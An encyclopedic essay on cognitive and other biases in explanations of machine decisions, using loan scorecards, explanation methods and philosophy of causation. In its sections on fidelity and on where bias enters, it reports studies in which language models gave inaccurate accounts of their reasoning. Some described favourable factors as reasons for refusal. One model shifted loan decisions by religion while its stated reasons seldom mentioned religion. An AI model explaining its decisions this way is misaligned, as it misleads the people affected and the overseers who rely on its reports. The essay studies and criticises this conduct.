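# Cognitive biases in explanation: are explanations of machine decisions inherently biased, and is the bias harmful?

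## Explanations of machine decisions and where bias can enter them

An explanation of a machine decision answers a question such as why a bank's software refused a loan instead of approving it, or why a school's system put a pupil in remedial classes. Much of the demand for such explanations comes from law. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state its "principal reasons", a duty that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people subject to decisions from high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems, a right to an explanation. Researchers who develop methods for producing explanations call their field explainable AI, or XAI.

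### Why a learned model is hard to read

In older software, a programmer wrote the rules. A learned model instead starts as a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program runs past cases through it, such as old loans with a record of who repaid, and adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit those cases well. Nobody writes a rule for refusing credit, and the finished numbers are not readable as one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interdependent variables, and that conveying this to a layperson is extremely hard. Such models are usually called black boxes because anyone can observe what goes in and what comes out, but the path between the two is obscure.

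Training also limits what an explanation can be about, because a model learns whatever in the old records predicts repayment, whether or not it causes repayment. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, therefore separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question "why am I not credit-worthy". An explanation of the decision answers the first question, but an applicant may easily mistake it for an answer to the second.

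### A loan scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which are simple enough for anyone to follow. Take an invented one that starts every applicant at 560 points and approves at 500. One applicant's card looks like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 560 |
| Income | +40 |
| Years at current address | +10 |
| Two missed payments (30 each) | −60 |
| Existing debt | −45 |
| Postcode | −20 |
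| **Total** | **485** |

The applicant falls 15 points short and the lender refuses. The calculation is open and simple, yet there are several correct explanations for the refusal. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored 515. Without the debt penalty the score would have been 530, and without the postcode penalty 505. Any one of these changes would have led to an approval.

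### Four kinds of explanation

A **feature attribution** gives each input of a model a number for its share in the output. The scorecard's points column is a feature attribution. A learned model has no such column, so a second program has to compute one. The most widely used method, SHAP, is based on an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. In one common version, the program switches the inputs one at a time from a reference profile to the applicant's values, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. On the scorecard the order makes no difference, because the points are added together. In a learned model two inputs may matter only in combination, and the averaging then determines how much credit each one gets.

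A **counterfactual explanation** states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. By their definition, the explanation lists the actual values of certain inputs, then gives other values that would have led to a different result with everything else held constant. A lender can produce this explanation by trying different inputs, without revealing anything about the model's internal workings. Usually many counterfactual explanations are true of the same decision, as with the applicant with 485 points.

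The third kind is a **stand-in model**, which researchers call a surrogate. It is a simpler model that imitates the outputs of the complicated one, either in all cases or only in cases close to the one in question, and people read it in place of the original. A bank might, for example, fit a scorecard like the one above to the decisions of a neural network. The 20-point postcode penalty would then be part of the scorecard, but might not reflect how the network works. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a general objection to stand-ins in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that if the stand-in matched the original completely, the original would be readable and nobody would need a stand-in, so the stand-in either departs from the original or matches it to an unknown degree. This argument shows that a stand-in isn't guaranteed to be right, but it could still be right on the particular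 point an applicant cares about.

Finally, an explanation can be **a language model's own account in words**. When a large language model makes the decision, a user can ask it for reasons. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the model generates these reasons by the same process as any other text, with no access to information about how it arrived at its answer. Language models are also used to explain another model's decision, by turning the numbers from SHAP into a paragraph that an applicant can read.

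### Fidelity and plausibility

These explanations can be judged by two standards that are easy to confuse. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to the person receiving it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should define and measure fidelity separately from plausibility, and treat fidelity as a matter of degree.

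An explanation can sound sensible without being true. Martens and colleagues imagine a refusal letter that cites "employment stability", a reason most readers would find sensible, when the model never used it. A true reason can also sound odd. US credit rules require a lender to give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even where the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, according to the official interpretation by the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (*Comment for 1002.9*).

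Fidelity is harder to measure than to define, because the measurer first has to decide what the explanation means. Shanklin and colleagues compare several measures in use, two of which are easy to try on the scorecard. Comprehensiveness measures whether the output changes when the named factors are removed. Sufficiency measures whether the named factors are enough to keep the output as it was. Suppose the lender names missed payments and debt. Removing both penalties raises the score to 590, an approval, and keeping only those two items gives 455, a refusal. The explanation does well on both tests, although it omits the postcode, and the lender would have approved the loan without the postcode penalty. An explanation that named only the postcode would pass the first test, because removing the postcode gives 505, an approval, but it would fail the second, because the postcode alone gives 540,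 also an approval. For more complicated models, Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### A biased decision is not a biased explanation

In ordinary talk about AI, "bias" usually means that a system's decisions treat some group of people worse than another. An explanation can also be biased, if it systematically departs from what it ought to convey. Either bias can occur without the other. For example, if the 20-point postcode penalty is unfair to a neighbourhood, a lender who prints the whole scorecard has made a biased decision and explained it without bias.

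Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied the explanation separately from the decision. They trained models to predict outcomes in lending, employment and education, excluding attributes such as sex, and had five language models turn the SHAP values behind unfavourable decisions into paragraphs. In the employment data, having one to five years' experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini, one of the smaller language models, described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this level of experience, so its paragraphs got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Turning the SHAP values into text therefore added an error that mainly affected women, whether or not the prediction model was biased. The two most faithful language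 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no group differences in fidelity, so the task does not inevitably produce this bias.

Sometimes both faults occur together. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of loan applications that differed in only one detail, and had them decide on each application and give their reasoning. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair, the written reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as a concern outweighed by other factors in the approval. A reader who saw only one of the two responses could not have noticed the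 inconsistency.

### Where bias gets in

Bias can enter through the person or method that produces the explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that the most common kind of error in the language models' paragraphs was a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. Most often, the model presented a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. Smaller models did this with more than half of the favourable points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. In a set of German loan records, having no checking account counted towards approval, but GPT-4o mini never described it that way.

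Methods that only do arithmetic carry assumptions too. A feature attribution depends on the reference profile the program compares the applicant with. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for writing refusal notices from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, who illustrated it with a favourable profile well up the range on every input. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the line between refusal and approval, since the applicant wants to know what separated them from approval. On the invented scorecard the difference could be large. If people who are only just approved typically lose 45 points for debt as well, a comparison with them would attribute none of the applicant's shortfall to debt.

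Someone must then choose what the explanation shows. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) observe that counterfactuals and lists of principal reasons both work by highlighting a few inputs and withholding the rest. In the United States, the CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The rules also forbid lenders to omit any principal reason, but let them choose among various methods for identifying the principal ones.

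Suppose the lender tells the applicant with 485 points that the reasons were missed payments and debt. Both reasons are true, and together they account for 105 of the 125 points the applicant lost, but the explanation leaves out the postcode. The applicant may usefully pay down debt, but will have no reason to ask whether a lender should penalise people for where they live. Three of the penalties could each reverse the decision if removed, and a rule that selected the smallest of them would put the postcode first. A rule that favoured things the applicant can readily change would leave it out again. Barocas and colleagues worry that counterfactual explanations may conceal in this way that a decision depended largely on something immutable, such as race. They add that the freedom to choose which reasons to give is a new kind of power for the lender, which it may use in its own interest.

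Choosing which reasons to report can mislead an applicant even when no one intends to. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which late payments add 3 to an applicant's risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 together, but nothing separately. The averaging method assigns 2 to each of these, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

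Even a faithful and complete explanation may leave a skewed impression, because the recipient also selects what to focus on. *Transparent AI* (2025) describes how confirmation bias can lead people to dwell on the parts of an explanation that support their existing beliefs and ignore the parts that contradict them. An applicant already convinced that banks care only about missed payments could read the full scorecard and take in only the part about missed payments. Martens and colleagues add an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they have grasped the logic of a model they still don't understand, and hindsight bias, in which they believe after reading the explanation that they could have predicted the result. Both works describe these effects as risks without measuring how often they occur.

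Lenders, programs and applicants here all select which factors to mention, as people generally do when they explain something. In a 2017 survey of the social sciences, Tim Miller called this selection biased and advised designers of AI explanations to build on it. Bernease Herman warned the same year that doing so could undermine transparency. Their disagreement leaves open whether anyone can explain a decision without selecting in this way, and whether a lender harms the applicant by mentioning the missed payments and the debt but not the postcode.

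## What counts as a bias

People call referees, coins, opinion polls and loan software biased, and philosophers and AI researchers define the word in several ways. The definition determines whether a loan refusal letter is biased if it mentions the missed payments and the debt but not the postcode.

### Deviation from a standard

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the widest definition of bias, as deviation from a standard. There are therefore as many types of bias as types of standard. For example, an estimate that deviates from the true population figure has a statistical bias, and a judgment that deviates from a moral norm has a moral bias. The definition leaves open whether any particular bias is bad.

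The same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London cite US figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the general population, so both are statistically biased. Whether either is morally biased depends on how jobs ought to be distributed, which the percentages don't show. Developers sometimes have to add a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. For example, they may deliberately train a program that allocates healthcare on data that reflect a fairer population than the present one.

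Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, object that this definition is too broad. Every crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, so every crime would be a bias. An athlete who failed a tryout would have given a biased performance, even if only 2% of the candidates made the team. The definition also covers accidents. A bank clerk who once types a debt of £4,500 as £5,400 has deviated from a standard, but most people would call that a slip. They would call it bias if the clerk's errors always made the debt larger.

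### Systematic departure from a genuine norm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly proposed a narrower definition in his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*. As Johnson (2024) describes it in *Varieties of Bias*, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. This excludes one-off errors, such as the clerk's slip, and departures from norms that are merely conventional or statistical. In a review of Kelly's book, Kishore (2024) gives the example of a US driver who accepts bookings from everyone except black women. The driver systematically violates a genuine moral norm.

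But some systematic departures from genuine norms do not seem to be biases. Johnson mentions a person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds people who regularly commit the same logical fallacy, and a basketball referee who has one rule wrong. A defender who steps sideways into the path of the player with the ball commits a foul, but this referee always penalises the player with the ball, and does so equally often for both teams. The reviewer considers the referee incompetent but not biased. A burglar who breaks into a house every Friday also departs systematically from a genuine moral norm, but does not seem biased for doing so.

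Kelly is aware of such cases and replies that he is offering an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for a sharpened version of an everyday concept, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer answers that logical fallacies are not marginal cases. This seems right, because people often use the word "biased" to distinguish a referee who favours one side from one who is just bad at the job.

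Other biases seem to break no genuine norm. A bent coin is biased, but nobody thinks it is at fault. Johnson's example is human vision, which works on the assumption that light comes from above, so shaded circles on a flat page look like bumps and hollows. The bumps and hollows are an illusion, but outdoors the assumption is usually correct, and vision scientists call it a bias without meaning that anything is wrong with it. To allow for these cases, Kelly gives the word a second, non-pejorative sense, in which the coin departs only from the standard set by a fair coin. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that this distinction fails to protect Kelly's definition from counterexamples, and doubts that the word has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), rejects the suggestion that every neutral use of the word is a misuse. Statisticians and vision scientists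 understand one another when they use it neutrally, which counts in Kelly's favour.

### Broken symmetry

Kelly also observes that in typical cases of bias, the broken norm is a symmetry, a requirement to treat like cases alike. A referee who penalises one team for something the other team gets away with breaks a symmetry between the teams, and the coin breaks a symmetry between heads and tails. The burglar and the person who says "girdle" break other kinds of norms.

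Waters and Honenberger define a bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They judge separately whether a bias is good or bad, by its effects on accuracy and fairness and by whether it breaks a rule of sound reasoning. For example, they think a hospital program should give more resources to patients at higher risk, even though this treats patients unequally.

This definition risks being as wide as the one it replaces. Waters and Honenberger write that any asymmetry in anything can be described as a bias of some kind, and they count preferences as asymmetries. A basketball team that hires better players over worse ones would then be biased, although the reviewer of Kelly's book gives this as a clear example of an unbiased choice. Only the phrase "contextually relevant" narrows the definition, and somebody has to decide what is relevant.

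Whether the referee with the mistaken rule counts as biased depends on that decision. The referee treats the two teams alike but always rules in favour of the defender, which breaks a symmetry between defence and attack. A coach whose team relied on driving at the basket could reasonably call that bias. Similarly, a bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to every reading is equally wrong for everyone, but its errors are always upwards. With a little ingenuity, anyone can find a broken symmetry behind almost any regular error.

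Waters and Honenberger therefore recommend that anyone who alleges a bias specify which symmetry is broken, and whether and why that is undesirable. Danks and London's definition differs from theirs over burglars and athletes, but it likewise requires anyone who alleges a bias to specify the relevant standard.

Impartial treatment is not necessarily good treatment either. The reviewer recalls a football player's remark that coach Vince Lombardi treated everyone the same, like dogs. A lender would be just as impartial if it sent every refused applicant the same uninformative sentence.

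### Statistical, cognitive and social bias

The word "bias" has three common uses in discussions of AI. Statistical bias is a consistent error in an estimate, as opposed to random scatter around the true value. Statisticians sometimes accept a little bias in exchange for less scatter.

A cognitive bias is a pattern in human judgment that departs from a norm of reasoning, such as logic or probability theory. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman established the idea in the 1970s. One of their examples is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily instances of it come to mind. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that such shortcuts are often well adapted to the situations in which people use them. *Adaptive Biases in the Wild*, which introduces a journal issue on the subject, accordingly allows that a cognitive bias may be negative, neutral or positive.

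A social bias affects how someone judges or treats people because of the groups they belong to. Statistical, cognitive and social biases can occur separately. For example, a lender that overestimates every applicant's risk by the same amount has a statistical bias but no obvious social bias.

In a survey, Johnson asks whether a single category could nevertheless cover them all. Johnson imagines that Mary applies to graduate school in mathematics and three evaluators reject her. The first believes that women are worse at abstract thought. The second sincerely supports equality but finds Mary somehow unsuitable. The third is a program trained on the records of past students who went on to successful careers, most of them men. Only the first holds a sexist belief, but all three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable.

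The account that Johnson favours defines a bias by its function. Evidence almost always fits more than one conclusion, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. A bias is whatever systematically steers a person or program towards some of those conclusions over others. The assumption that light comes from above does this for vision, and a stereotype does it for a prejudiced evaluator. The equivalent in machine learning is inductive bias, a term the computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced in 1980. Past cases alone never determine what a program should predict about new ones, so a program with no inductive bias could not generalise.

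An advantage of this account is that it includes biases that nobody holds as a belief. Johnson adds a fourth evaluator, who sees only Mary's test scores and no information about gender. Johnson argues that this evaluator may still have a gender bias if women score lower because they have less access to test preparation. The postcode on a scorecard could work the same way.

In his 2025 reply, Kelly objects that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. Johnson concedes in a note that confirmation bias is an awkward case for the account, since a person with that bias disregards evidence that may be decisive. The language models that misreported SHAP values are another awkward case, because the values already determined which way each factor counted. Johnson's account better fits the lender's choice of which two penalties to mention, because the scorecard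 does not determine that choice.

### The bias paradox

If nobody can learn anything without biases, it is unclear what is wrong with being biased. The philosopher Louise Antony, on whose work Johnson builds, named this the bias paradox. It arose from feminist criticism of academia in the 1980s. Feminist scholars showed that men's domination of several fields had distorted the results. Many also argued that impartiality was an unattainable ideal that disguised the particular outlook of privileged men. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, points out that the second argument undermines the first, because someone who rejects the ideal of impartiality needs another reason to object to men's partiality. Heikes (2004), in *The Bias Paradox*, argues that the problem affects any theory of knowledge that rejects absolute objectivity.

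Antony's solution is to accept that people need biases. Children master their native language by about age four, from speech that is compatible with many different grammars, and Antony thinks they could not do this without inborn assumptions. In her view, whether a bias is good or bad depends on the environment in which it operates. A magician may use a biased coin to delight an audience, but using the same coin to bet against people who think it is fair violates their trust.

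Human generalisation works similarly. People accept that ticks carry Lyme disease although only a tiny fraction do, and this habit is usually harmless. The same habit produces prejudice when people generalise from a few violent members of a religious minority to all of them.

In one of Antony's examples, someone asks why there are so few women scientists at Harvard and is told that women want to be mothers. Antony grants that this generalisation may be true, but as an explanation it implies that the preference is part of women's nature, and it draws attention away from the conditions that make women, but not men, choose between a family and a career.

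Antony keeps objectivity as an ideal but redefines it as disinterestedness. People are objective to the extent that they have no stake in the result of their inquiry, which is why tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking. By this test, a lender is poorly placed to choose the reasons in its own refusal letters.

This solution has difficulties. Scheman (2013), a critic, understands Antony to hold that questions about knowledge come before political ones. On that reading, reliable methods of inquiry are good for everyone, and the task of politics is to ensure that the privileged follow them and that others have access to them. But if a bias is bad only in an unjust environment, people cannot criticise it until they know whether their environment is unjust, and they must find that out using the same biased faculties. The test works best where an independent check is available,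 such as tossing a suspect coin a few hundred times. There is no comparably simple way to check whether a society is unjust.

Another response is that there is no contradiction. Standpoint theories hold both that all knowledge is partial and that some social positions give a better view than others. Engqvist (2020), in *Bias Paradox*, defends these theories against the charge that they refute themselves.

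Separating the standards removes much of the paradox. Waters and Honenberger note that a learning program is necessarily biased only in the very limited sense that it favours some of the generalisations that fit its data over others. The program may still be accurate and treat people fairly. Someone who complains of prejudice is objecting to inaccuracy or unfairness, so pointing out that all learning goes beyond the data does not answer the complaint.

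### Norms for an explanation

An explanation can depart from several norms. Suppose the lender always reports the two largest penalties. For the applicant with 485 points, this rule produces the letter about missed payments and debt. The rule, more than any single letter, could be systematically biased.

| Norm | What it requires | Does the lender's rule depart from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Mention everything that counted | Yes, the rule drops any smaller penalty |
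| Fidelity | Match what the scorecard did | No, both penalties are real and are the largest |
| Relevance | Answer the question the person asked | It depends on the question |
| Probability theory | Keep degrees of belief in line with the evidence | No, but a reader of the letter might |
| Equal service | Inform different people equally well | Yes, some applicants learn less than others |

Relevance depends on the contrast case, the alternative that the person asking has in mind. If the applicant asks why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, the letter gives a relevant answer, since removing either penalty would have led to approval. Suppose instead that the applicant asks why the lender approved a colleague across town who has the same income, debts and payment record. The colleague scored 505, and the 20 points for the postcode account for the whole difference between them.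 The letter is still true, but it does not answer this question, and the lender's rule would fail every similar applicant in the same way.

Probability theory applies mainly to the reader's conclusions. Under this rule, every refused applicant with these penalties for missed payments and debt gets the same letter, whether or not they also received a smaller postcode penalty. The omission of postcode from the letter is therefore no evidence that it did not count. An applicant who knows the rule and still treats the omission as evidence makes a reasoning error, which would be a cognitive bias if people made it regularly.

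The failure of equal service is easy to miss because the lender applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose two refused applicants both have penalties for missed payments and debt, and one also has a penalty for their postcode. Both letters list only the first two penalties, so one applicant gets a complete list while the other never learns about the postcode penalty. As with the evaluator who saw only Mary's test scores, an identical procedure can serve one group worse.

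An explanation that departs from a norm is not always flawed. A complete list of every factor that influenced a decision might be too long to use. Norms can also conflict, as when an answer can only be made shorter and more relevant by leaving something out.

An applicant who calls the letter biased and a lender who denies it may therefore both be right, if the applicant is judging its completeness and the lender its fidelity. In *Bias, Norms, Introspection, and the Bias Blind Spot*, Kelly uses his definition to explain why people accused of bias so often reply that the accuser is the biased one. As Johnson explains the idea, people measure themselves and others by their own norms, so each side finds itself unbiased and the other biased. If the applicant doesn't name a norm, the lender has nothing definite to check. If the applicant says that the letters regularly hide the postcode penalty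 from the people it affects, the lender can look through its files, and must then defend the practice or change it.

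## The argument that every explanation is biased

A lender accused of hiding the postcode penalty could reply that every explanation leaves something out, so every explanation is biased and its own letters are no worse than any others. That reply relies on an argument with four premises:

1. An event has more causes than anyone can state.
2. Anyone who explains an event therefore has to select among its causes.
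3. People select according to their own habits and interests, and not only according to what caused what.
4. Selecting in that way is biased.

Miller (2017) accepts something close to all four in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that explanations are "selected (in a biased manner)". According to Miller, people rarely expect anyone to give the complete cause of an event. They are good at picking out one or two causes, but cognitive biases influence which ones they pick.

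Miller nevertheless wants designers of AI systems to build on these biases. People who ask for an explanation usually care about only a few of the causes, so a complete list would not serve them. The engineers who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful, a situation Miller compares to "the inmates running the asylum". De Graaf and Malle add that because people attribute human traits to machines, they expect machines to explain decisions the way people do. These are good reasons to think that people will understand and accept human-style explanations, but not that the explanations will be accurate. Miller even allows that a less likely explanation may sometimes be preferable if it is more convincing.

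### More causes than anyone can state

The first premise draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. That history includes the event's causes, the causes of those causes, and so on, in principle back to the Big Bang. Even a short part of it contains many causes. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager under the influence of drugs drives a truck into his car. The psychologist Denis Hilton's diagram of the story contained over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident.

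The philosopher N. R. Hanson made a similar point about another road death. A physician could correctly attribute it to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the turning.

The first premise is true of the whole history of a decision, even though the lender could print every line of the loan scorecard. The card covers only the last step of that history. It does not show why the applicant missed two payments, why the lender deducts 30 points for each, or why the boundary between two postcodes runs down one street and not the next. A narrower question, such as which points the lender added and subtracted, can have a complete answer. For a learned model, even that answer would be far too long for an applicant to use, so someone still has to select what to include.

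Lewis required an explanation to give only *some* information about the causal history. By that standard, a true but incomplete explanation is not defective, so the first two premises do not show that anything is biased. But John Stuart Mill, as Miller reports, thought that choosing one cause over the others was essentially arbitrary and philosophically wrong. The philosopher Germund Hesslow later objected that the choice cannot be arbitrary, because people tend to make the same choices. Their agreement does show that they are not choosing at random, but they could still share a bias.

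### Selection that answers a question

Hesslow also explained the agreement, starting from the idea that people who ask why usually have a contrast case in mind. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who stresses "Adam" is asking why he, rather than someone else, ate the apple, while someone who stresses "apple" is asking why he ate that rather than some other food.

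An answer that suits one contrast case may be useless for another. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but it explains nothing if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do that too.

In Hesslow's theory, people always explain a difference between one object and others, and they select the causes that account for it. The philosopher Peter Lipton independently reached a similar rule. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, a person must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of what did not. Miller applies the idea to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. If the program labels one picture a fly and another a beetle, the fly's six legs do not explain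 the difference, because beetles also have six legs. The number of eyes does explain it, because flies have five eyes and beetles have two in the program's simple table of features.

The same rule explains why people rarely mention some causes. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere. Hilton and his colleague Ben Slugoski observed that people cite the seals. Oxygen is present at every launch, so it doesn't explain why this one ended in disaster when others didn't.

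Chin-Parker and Cantelon tested the role of contrast by showing people robots of different categories. Participants who described the robots mentioned more features overall than those who explained why a robot belonged to its category. The explainers concentrated on the features that set that category apart.

All this counts against the fourth premise. A shop assistant who tells a customer only the price of the coat they asked about has not given a biased answer. Likewise, someone who cites the seals and leaves out the oxygen has answered the question. According to Miller, people select explanations mainly by the difference between what happened and the contrast case, so much of the selection that the survey calls biased need not depart from any norm except completeness.

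However, a contrast case does not always narrow a question to one correct answer. Some questions may have no contrast case. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people are sometimes curious about how a plain fact came about, without comparing it with anything. Other questions have a clear contrast case but still have several correct answers. If the applicant with 485 points asks why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, the missed payments, the debt and the postcode are all correct answers.

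The explainer may also choose the contrast case. The applicant may want to know why the lender approved the colleague across town, whose card differs only in the postcode. If the lender answers the standard question instead, it can cite missed payments and debt without mentioning the postcode.

### The preference for unusual causes

When the question leaves several possible causes, people choose among them in regular ways. For example, they favour simple explanations and recent or deliberate causes. They also favour unusual causes, a preference that researchers have studied in particular detail.

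Kahneman and Tversky gave people one of two versions of the story about Mr Jones. In one he drove home by an unusual route, and in the other he took his usual route but left early. Participants imagined they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to change the route in the first version and the departure time in the second. Other participants, who imagined they were the truck driver's relatives, more often changed something he had done. Point of view therefore affected which cause people picked for the same accident.

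Moral rules have a similar effect. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, told people about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them despite her reminders. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did, although it arose only because both took pens.

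Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, repeated the experiment but changed the story to mention only that both people went to look for a pen. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the professor from 1 to 7. Agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.32 when the rules forbade professors to use the pens and 3.70 when the rules allowed it. But the rules made no significant difference to agreement that the professor took a pen, which averaged 5.82 and 5.97 respectively. Schwenkler and Sievers suspect that the effect has to do with the word "cause", which people often use to hold someone responsible. They concede that the two statements also differ because the shortage resulted from two people's actions and taking a pen did not.

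When people judge what caused something, their views about what is proper can outweigh what is common. Roxborough and Cumby changed the story so that professors always took pens, while assistants, who had permission, normally never did. Participants still tended to pick the professor as the cause, although the assistant had done something unusual. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people with opposite moral views on abortion and euthanasia reached correspondingly opposite conclusions about what the people in the study's stories had caused.

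Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed a formula for such judgments. They suggest that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and that normal events, meaning those that are common or proper, come to mind more easily. When the cause was unusual, people tend to imagine the situation without it and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. This tests whether the cause was necessary. When the cause was normal, they tend to imagine it present while other circumstances vary, which tests whether it was sufficient. The formula weights the two tests accordingly:

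strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) is a number from 0 to 1 for how normal the cause C is. In one example, a forest fire needed both a lit match, with a normality of 0.01, and oxygen, with a normality of 0.99. The fire would not have happened if either had been missing, so the necessity of each is 1. Each is sufficient only if the other is present, so sufficiency is 0.99 for the match and 0.01 for the oxygen. The strength of the match is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.9999, and that of the oxygen is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0199.

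The formula gives the opposite result when both causes were present and either would have been enough. Each cause was then sufficient but not necessary, so its strength is P(C). If the formula is right, people will consider an unusual cause *less* of a cause than a normal one. Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that predicted this, and they ran two experiments to test it.

They recruited 480 people online for each experiment, and 426 and 370 remained after they excluded those who failed questions about the story. Each participant read a single story. In one of them Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. In some versions the detector needs two people to set it off, and in others one is enough. Suzy always has permission to be there, while Billy may or may not. Participants then rated their agreement that Billy caused the detector to go off, again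 from 1 to 7. The second experiment used events that were statistically likely or unlikely in place of rules. The average ratings across all the stories were as follows:

| The cause | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Broke no rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Was statistically unusual | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Was statistically normal | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The preference reversed as predicted, for both rules and statistics. This is hard to explain if people call someone a cause because they want to blame them. Billy does the same forbidden thing whether the detector needs one person or two, yet breaking the rule raised the ratings in one case and lowered them in the other.

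### Whether the preference is a mistake

These experiments support the third premise, because people's choice of cause varied with rules and points of view while the causal structure stayed the same. They support the fourth premise only if a preference for unusual causes departs from a norm that explanations should meet.

One defence of the preference is that it picks out causes that are useful to know about. A cause is portable if it would bring about the outcome in many different circumstances. A lit match is a portable cause of forest fires because oxygen is almost always present. To measure portability, a person or program can simulate many versions of a situation, including each version as often as it is likely to occur, then change the candidate cause in each one and record how much the outcome changes. If nothing else influences both the cause and the outcome, the average change, put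 on a standard scale, equals the correlation between them. With the forest fire figures, the correlation with the fire is about 0.99 for the match and 0.01 for the oxygen.

Judgments about a casino game fit this measure well. A player named Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if the first is green and the second is blue. Participants rated the green ball as more of a cause of the win when green balls were rarer, and as less of a cause when blue balls were rarer. A version of the correlation measure that weighs the two balls against each other predicted these ratings better than rival measures, including the formula of Icard and colleagues. In a version of the game where either ball was enough to win, the correlation measure did about as well as that formula.

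If people judge causes in roughly this way, preferring the match to the oxygen is rational, because it directs attention to the factor that someone could most usefully change to get a different result next time. However, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first, the measure wrongly counts Billy's rock as a cause of the breakage, because it would have made a difference in other circumstances. The calculation also deals only with how common a cause is, so judging causes by whether they broke a rule would need a further argument.

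Harding and colleagues defend the preference as a feature of good conversation. In their example, Alice returns from a work trip with a tan, and Bob asks how she got it. She says she was in Rome, and Bob infers that it was sunny and that she spent time outdoors. Her reply wouldn't help if Bob already knew about the trip, or knew that it had rained in Rome all week. A speaker who wants to inform a listener should therefore consider what the listener knows. Harding and colleagues use this principle to derive the pattern in the experiments, in which people favour the unusual cause when both causes are needed for the outcome and the normal cause when either would be enough. On this account, the selection of causes follows the listener's interests as well as the speaker's, and ignoring the listener's interests would make an explanation worse.

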